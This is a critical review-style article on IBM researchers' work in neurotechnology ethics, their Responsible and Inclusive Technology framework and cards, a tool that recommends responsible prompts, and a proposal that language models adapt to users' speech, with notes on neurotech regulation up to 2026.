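*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that ethics work at other companies depended on individuals without institutional support. Product teams rarely made it a priority, performance metrics discouraged it, and frequent reorganisations disrupted it. IBM may do better, because it has a standing board and a formal review process. Rossi calls the board "proactive and agile" in remarks that IBM published, but she co-chairs it, so her assessment is not independent.

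Berger and Rossi acknowledge that AI has harmed communities and that remedies often came afterwards, and they give this as a reason to start earlier with neurotechnology. Their argument does not depend on AI ethics having succeeded, because a new industry can learn from another's failures. Judging by the evidence from Ali and colleagues, the most important lesson for neurotechnology is that ethics staff need the authority to delay a product, which a framework alone does not give them.

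Berger spoke on an International Neuroethics Society panel about this problem in Munich on 24 April 2025. The panel discussed embedded ethics, in which ethicists work inside the teams that develop a technology. Embedded ethicists see decisions early enough to change them, but they also depend on the company for their jobs. The organisers cited the Neuron article as background and asked what the neurotechnology industry could learn from successes and difficulties in AI. The other panellists were Stuart McLennan, a bioethicist who has helped to develop the embedded approach for medical AI, and Jacob Robinson, the chief executive of the implant company Motif Neurotech.

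Berger and Rossi present their article as the perspective of a company active in both AI and neurotechnology, and count this as a strength. Working at IBM gives them knowledge that outsiders lack, but IBM sells software for governing AI and benefits if regulators and customers come to see company-run governance as a proven method. *How Neurotech Start-Ups Envision Ethical Futures* discusses IBM's 2020 call for action alongside statements by Neuralink and Facebook, and describes a growing tension between the benefits of company-led neurotechnology and its ethical and social consequences.

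The 2023 article includes laws among the useful tools rather than arguing for self-regulation, and warns that companies may be selling neurotechnology faster than policymakers can protect consumers. Its company perspective shows more in what it omits, such as any discussion of who could overrule a firm that ignores its own ethics board. Axios had already pointed out in 2020 that codes of ethics might mean little to someone as independent as Elon Musk, Neuralink's founder.

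### Whose values?

Berger and Rossi say that Western norms heavily influence the values on their list, and that much neurodata comes from Western settings. Some of the concepts may therefore not suit other cultures. "Identity" is a likely example, because societies differ on how separate a person's self is from family and community. They call for research on how communities redefine or reorder the issues, but do not revise their own list of eight.

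Salles and Farisco (2024) develop this point in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, where they cite both of Berger and Rossi's articles and propose that neuroethics and AI ethics work together on concepts, culture and governance. Joint work on concepts would involve agreeing on what shared words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness" mean in each field. They object, for instance, to calling a computer model of some brain functions a "digital twin", because the public may imagine a complete copy.

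Berger and Rossi suggest that neuroethics sounds Western partly because the main neurotechnology companies are in the United States and Europe, while investment in AI is spread more widely. They want some common global rules but warn that insisting on shared values can look like colonialism to people who had no part in choosing them, a tension they leave unresolved. Eke (2024), in *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa*, agrees with them that most of the concerns are old ones that neurotechnology amplifies, and finds an obvious lack of regulatory oversight as the devices reach African countries.

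### Rules since 2025

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard in the field, on 11 November 2025. Smedley (2025) reports that it followed six years of work closely tied to UNESCO's work on AI ethics. UNESCO thus moved from AI to neurotechnology in much the way Berger and Rossi had recommended. The text addresses private companies as well as states, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

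The European Commission's ethics advisers went further in September 2026, arguing that the whole system of devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices poses "a different governance challenge" from protecting individuals' data. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, followed with a paper on governing neurodata, which LaCasse covered that October in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*.

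UN Secretary-General António Guterres made narrower and firmer recommendations in a report dated 27 August 2026. He asked states to prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in their justice systems, including brain-based lie detection and attempts to decode thoughts or memories. His recommendations do not bind governments either, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). Guterres also warned that recordings from a gaming headset or wellness gadget could be used as evidence in court, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). Five years earlier, IBM had opposed using brain-computer interfaces to test truthfulness in legal proceedings.

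Some US states have passed laws on consumer data from the nervous system, as Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge* describes, but the country still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the commission must proceed case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, which the Food and Drug Administration oversees.

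## Tools for responsible technology inside IBM

Berger and her colleagues on the R&I team have built tools that get engineers, researchers and salespeople to think about social effects while they can still change the product. The R&I Framework is a set of themes and questions, and the R&I Cards are an online game in which a team considers those questions. The group published both in 2023. Since then Berger has worked on software that suggests more responsible instructions for language models, and has argued that the models should adapt to how their users talk.

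### Responsibility in a business-to-business company

IBM mainly sells to other companies. A hospital group, for example, might buy its software and use it on patients whom IBM's engineers never meet. *Responsible and Inclusive Technology Framework* (Becerra Sandoval, de Santana and colleagues, 2023), whose five authors include Berger and Hobson, describes how this distance affects the engineers. They hear from the client, so they tend to judge a product by its effect on the client. They seldom find out how it works in use, and contract deadlines leave them little time to think about whom it might harm.

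Each party in the supply chain can also deny responsibility. If the software harms a patient, the developer can say that she built only one component, the consultant that he sold what the client wanted, and the hospital that it trusted its supplier. Becerra Sandoval and colleagues draw on the philosopher Trystan Goetze, who argues that people are "morally entangled" with the systems whose behaviour they shape. On this view, the developer shares responsibility for what the software does, even though someone else runs it. The framework has no rule for deciding how large her share is.

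### The framework and an invented health product

The framework has four themes: history, stakeholders, impacts and outcomes, and practices and actions. A stakeholder is anyone or anything that influences the work, is affected by it or cares about it, in the past, present or future. The questions under each theme cover three "driving forces". "Self" is the individual or project team, "business" includes the wider company, its clients and its competitors, and "society" includes users, communities, lawmakers and the environment. The same person can fall under more than one force, such as an engineer who is also a patient.

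Becerra Sandoval and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional team, a composite of real ones, that wants to turn its research into a product for a healthcare client. When asked to list its stakeholders, the team names the client, the client's customers, its own company and some competitors. Nobody names the team itself, although the researchers want a publication, the developers face a rushed deadline and the consultant may earn a commission. Nobody mentions the people who will have to maintain the product either. At a second workshop, the team adds "patients" and "communities", with almost no detail. One member assumes the product will help society by cutting healthcare costs. Another is uneasy about never finding out whether it helped anyone.

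The four themes would add to this team's work. Under history, the team would find out which patients have had trouble getting care, and why. Under stakeholders, it would break "patients" down by age, location and health insurance. Under impacts and outcomes, it would check whether the product cuts costs and who would keep the savings. Under practices and actions, it might involve patients in the design, give them a way to report problems, or drop the project.

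In the framework, Becerra Sandoval and colleagues also want teams to treat three common assumptions as hypotheses and look for evidence: that technology can solve any social problem, that a product that works in one place will work everywhere, and that new technology is good until someone misuses it. The third is probably the most awkward for a company to question, because that can mean asking whether to build a product at all.

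They accept that a project may need to stop, but offer no guidance on when to stop it or which remedy to choose. They also admit that developers may have no say over who buys their work. Because the real projects they advised on were confidential, their only published case is fictional. They list "How do we measure the impact of the framework?" as an open question.

### The R&I Cards

Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards*, describe how they turned the framework into an online deck of 106 questions. The four themes became the suits. The questions also fall into four phases of increasing difficulty:

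- **Getting started** covers the project's aims, scope and methods.
- **Information gathering** calls for some knowledge of the technology's history and a willingness to consider its possible harms.
- **Getting specific** introduces ideas about equity and justice.
- **Call to action** asks how to prevent or reduce harm.

One card reads, "What are the motivations behind this project for you and your team?", followed by the same question about business stakeholders. The question on another card is who, among the people with the least power over decisions, would be most affected by the work.

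The software assigns each card to a named player, who can answer, pass or open the question to everyone. In earlier workshops, the designers had seen uncomfortable exchanges between managers and employees, and between senior and junior researchers. They expected that having software assign the turns would make it harder for senior staff to dominate. An online deck also suits teams in several countries, and the designers can reword a question without reprinting cards.

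### Five workshops and two interviews

The researchers tested successive versions of the cards with two teams in Brazil and three in the United States, 21 people in all. Each team met by video call for about 45 minutes of play and 15 minutes of discussion. One player shared a screen and drew the cards, and the researchers rarely intervened.

| Version | Team | Players | Cards discussed | Main problem | Change in the next version |
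|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client-focused design team, Brazil | 7 | 8 | Players and questions came up repeatedly | Players take turns in a cycle |
| 2 | Client-focused team, Brazil | 4 | 6 | No instructions, and questions in a confusing order | Instructions, suits and phases |
| 3 | Project managers, US | 3 | 4 | A complicated screen, and no clear topic | Shorter instructions and a box for the topic |
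| 4 | Senior researchers, US | 3 | 13 | Players misunderstood "phase" | Small changes in style |
| 5 | Accessibility specialists, US | 4 | 9 | Only a visual cue showed whose turn it was | Better support for screen readers, and a timer |

The designers then tested a sixth version in individual sessions with two colleagues in Brazil. A blind participant using a screen reader found the game's accessibility adequate. An autistic participant skipped a card because it contained two questions, and asked for shorter questions with images or more context. The study included no team session with this version.

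Several players said what they would do differently. The first team realised that some of its audiences couldn't follow slides in English and said it would translate them. The accessibility team noticed that its web pages could send disabled users round in circles, and agreed to raise this with the larger team. It also discussed asking users of its system for permission to contact them later. One member said the team relied on "little scraps of information" about who its users were, a small example of the business-to-business problem.

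Players in the second workshop realised that they were stakeholders in their own technology. In the third workshop, a project manager imagined using the cards for planning, with three people getting through ten cards in 30 minutes, which is faster than any of the five teams played.

### How much the workshops tested

Each session covered 4% to 12% of the current deck. All 106 cards would take about six hours at the fastest team's pace and about twenty hours at the slowest team's. The last three teams, which played after the designers had introduced phases, drew 22 of their 26 cards from the introductory phase. No team reached the cards on a project's legal and political implications, or on communities that have avoided a technology. Much of what makes the framework different from an ordinary list of stakeholders therefore went untested. The designers have since made a shorter "core deck",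 which seems a sensible response.

The evidence that the cards reduce the influence of rank is thin. The best evidence comes from the first workshop, where interns played alongside senior staff and one participant said the game made it "possible for everyone to talk". But in that version of the game, players were picked at random and the same person could be picked repeatedly, so equal turns can't explain the effect, though the novelty of playing a game at work might. The researchers reported no measurements of speaking time and didn't compare the workshop with an ordinary meeting.

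The researchers recruited people they could easily reach and volunteers who answered a company-wide message. These participants probably care more about ethics than most product teams do. The people who designed the cards also observed the sessions and interpreted the results. They didn't follow up with the teams, so it is unknown whether anyone translated the slides or fixed the web pages. They also didn't measure whether any later product did less harm. The workshops show that the cards can start useful conversations among willing colleagues.

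Elsayed-Ali and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They add that a team may lack the time to reflect, or the authority to act on what it finds. They write that critical reflection must be "accompanied by other mechanisms that advance systemic and industry-wide ...". IBM's existing internal ethics review could be one such mechanism. A reviewer could require a team to answer a few of the harder cards before its project goes ahead.

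There is little public evidence that product teams have used the cards since 2023. The framework has had a clearer influence on the R&I team's own research. *A Framework for Lightweight Responsible Prompting Recommendation* (Machado, Berger and colleagues, 2025) cites it as the inspiration for a tool that helps people write instructions for language models. Berger and de Santana helped create both the framework and the tool, so this is not independent adoption.

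### Recommending more responsible prompts

A prompt is the text used to instruct a language model. The tool checks a prompt as the user writes it and suggests up to five sentences to add and up to five to remove. The user can ignore the suggestions.

To decide which values the tool should promote, the researchers interviewed 10 IT professionals who worked on language models at IBM. They then compiled 2,047 sentences, some expressing values such as inclusion and others containing harmful requests. They took or adapted the harmful ones from two public collections that developers use to test language models.

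de Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Recommend More Responsible Prompts?*, explain how the tool works. A small language model represents each sentence as 384 numbers and places similar meanings close together, much as Berger's analysis of patient interviews had done with words. The tool compares the last sentence of the prompt with the positive sentences in its collection, and recommends those with a similarity score between about 0.3 and 0.6. Anything lower is probably off the subject, and anything higher probably repeats what the user has already written. To find text to remove, it compares every sentence in the prompt with the harmful examples and flags close matches.

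Colleagues who had not built the software wrote 40 test prompts, some deliberately tricky. One was a request for a list of overlooked stakeholders to *exclude* from a meeting, worded almost the same as a recommended sentence about including them. Three researchers judged the suggestions from the tool and from five language models. Missed cases and false alarms both lower the F1 scores below, which range from 0 to 1. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training for this task.

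| System | Additions | Removals | Time to read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's tool | 0.591 | 0.500 | 7 seconds |
| Granite 13B | 0.655 | 0.100 | 2 min 18 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.261 | 0.182 | 4 min 42 s |
| Merlinite 7B | 0.311 | 0.000 | 30 seconds |
| Merlinite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.000 | 9 seconds |
| Granite 7B, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.160 | 41 seconds |

de Santana and colleagues conclude that their tool has the best balance between the two tasks, which is fair, but its results were modest. The published scores imply that it made good additions to 13 prompts, rightly added nothing to 9, and was wrong on 18. On removals, it correctly flagged harmful text in only three prompts and made six mistakes.

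The comparison with the fine-tuned models is also unreliable. The researchers built the training examples partly from the 40 test prompts, so the scores of 0.933 are probably too high. All five models were small, and the researchers accept that larger ones might do better. Models in late 2026 are far better at following instructions, so the answer to the question in the paper's title may well have changed. The tool's advantages in speed and cost are likely to last longer.

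In a companion study, *Responsible Prompting Recommendation*, Santana, Berger and colleagues (2025) held sessions with 20 IT professionals who tried the tool. They concluded that the tool could help beginners and make people more aware of responsible AI as they write. They also found that suggestions should stay close to the user's text while offering a variety of values. As with the cards, greater awareness does not necessarily make a product less harmful.

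The choice of values is a weakness. The main criticism in the framework behind the tool is that technologists don't hear from the people they affect, yet the researchers drew the tool's values from interviews with ten technologists. They have published the code and the sentences, so a patients' group could in principle write its own list of values. So far, the main signs of wider use are that the AI Alliance, an industry and university group that IBM helped to found, lists the tool among its projects in *Responsible prompting*, and that IBM teaches it in a 30-minute online lab, *Craft Responsible Prompts*.

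*The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026), which is not about IBM's tool, argues that no prompt can correct biased or incomplete training data, and that responsibility doesn't rest with the user alone. A company that gives its customers a prompting tool is still responsible for the model it sells them.

### Should a model talk like its user?

Berger has also considered how language models should reply. In linguistics, unlike in AI ethics, "alignment" means people's tendency to pick up each other's words, grammar and manner of speaking in conversation. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 experiment in which partners playing a maze game settled on a shared way of describing locations.

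In *Humans Linguistically Align to their Conversational Partners, and Language Models Should Too* (2024), Ostrand and Berger use the word in this linguistic sense. The article is a short position paper for a machine learning workshop and contains no new experiment. Ostrand and Berger argue that listeners constantly predict what a partner will say, based on who the partner is and how that person has talked before. A sentence takes more effort to understand when it breaks the pattern, as when a child talks about drinking wine. People form such expectations about computers too. In earlier studies, users of chatbots that matched their language reported more engagement and less mental effort.

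They therefore want a model to keep a profile of each user's language, match its replies to that profile, and adjust gradually during the conversation. If someone writes about tea in short, simple sentences with many spelling mistakes, the model should reply in simple sentences too and avoid words such as "tisane" and "astringent".

This would help many people who are still learning a language, but the model could easily be wrong about a user. A person who spells badly may be dyslexic or in a hurry, and may still understand "astringent". Berger and Baria had warned in their review of pain research against treating one way of speaking as normal. Users should at least be able to see their profile and correct it.

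A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot that matches users' language could lead them to believe its mistakes. Ostrand and Berger cite evidence that users think such a chatbot is more accurate, and they count this among the benefits, but matching someone's vocabulary doesn't make an answer any truer. They recognise the danger of excessive trust, along with surveillance and manipulation, and leave the remedies to future research.

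Storing only abstract features of language, and no other personal details, is meant to limit the privacy risk. Berger's earlier work suggests that this protects people less than it seems to, because a record of how someone talks can reveal things they never chose to disclose. She had used features of patients' speech to identify who responded to a placebo.

Ostrand and Berger's 2024 premise that language models do not adapt to individual users has since weakened. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2026) tested sixteen models on existing dialogues and found that they converged strongly on the style of the conversation. This adaptation within a single conversation falls short of the lasting user profile that Ostrand and Berger proposed, but it makes the risks of adaptation more pressing than the call to start adapting. In *How desirable is alignment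 between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?*, Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues (2025) ask how far such adaptation is desirable at all.
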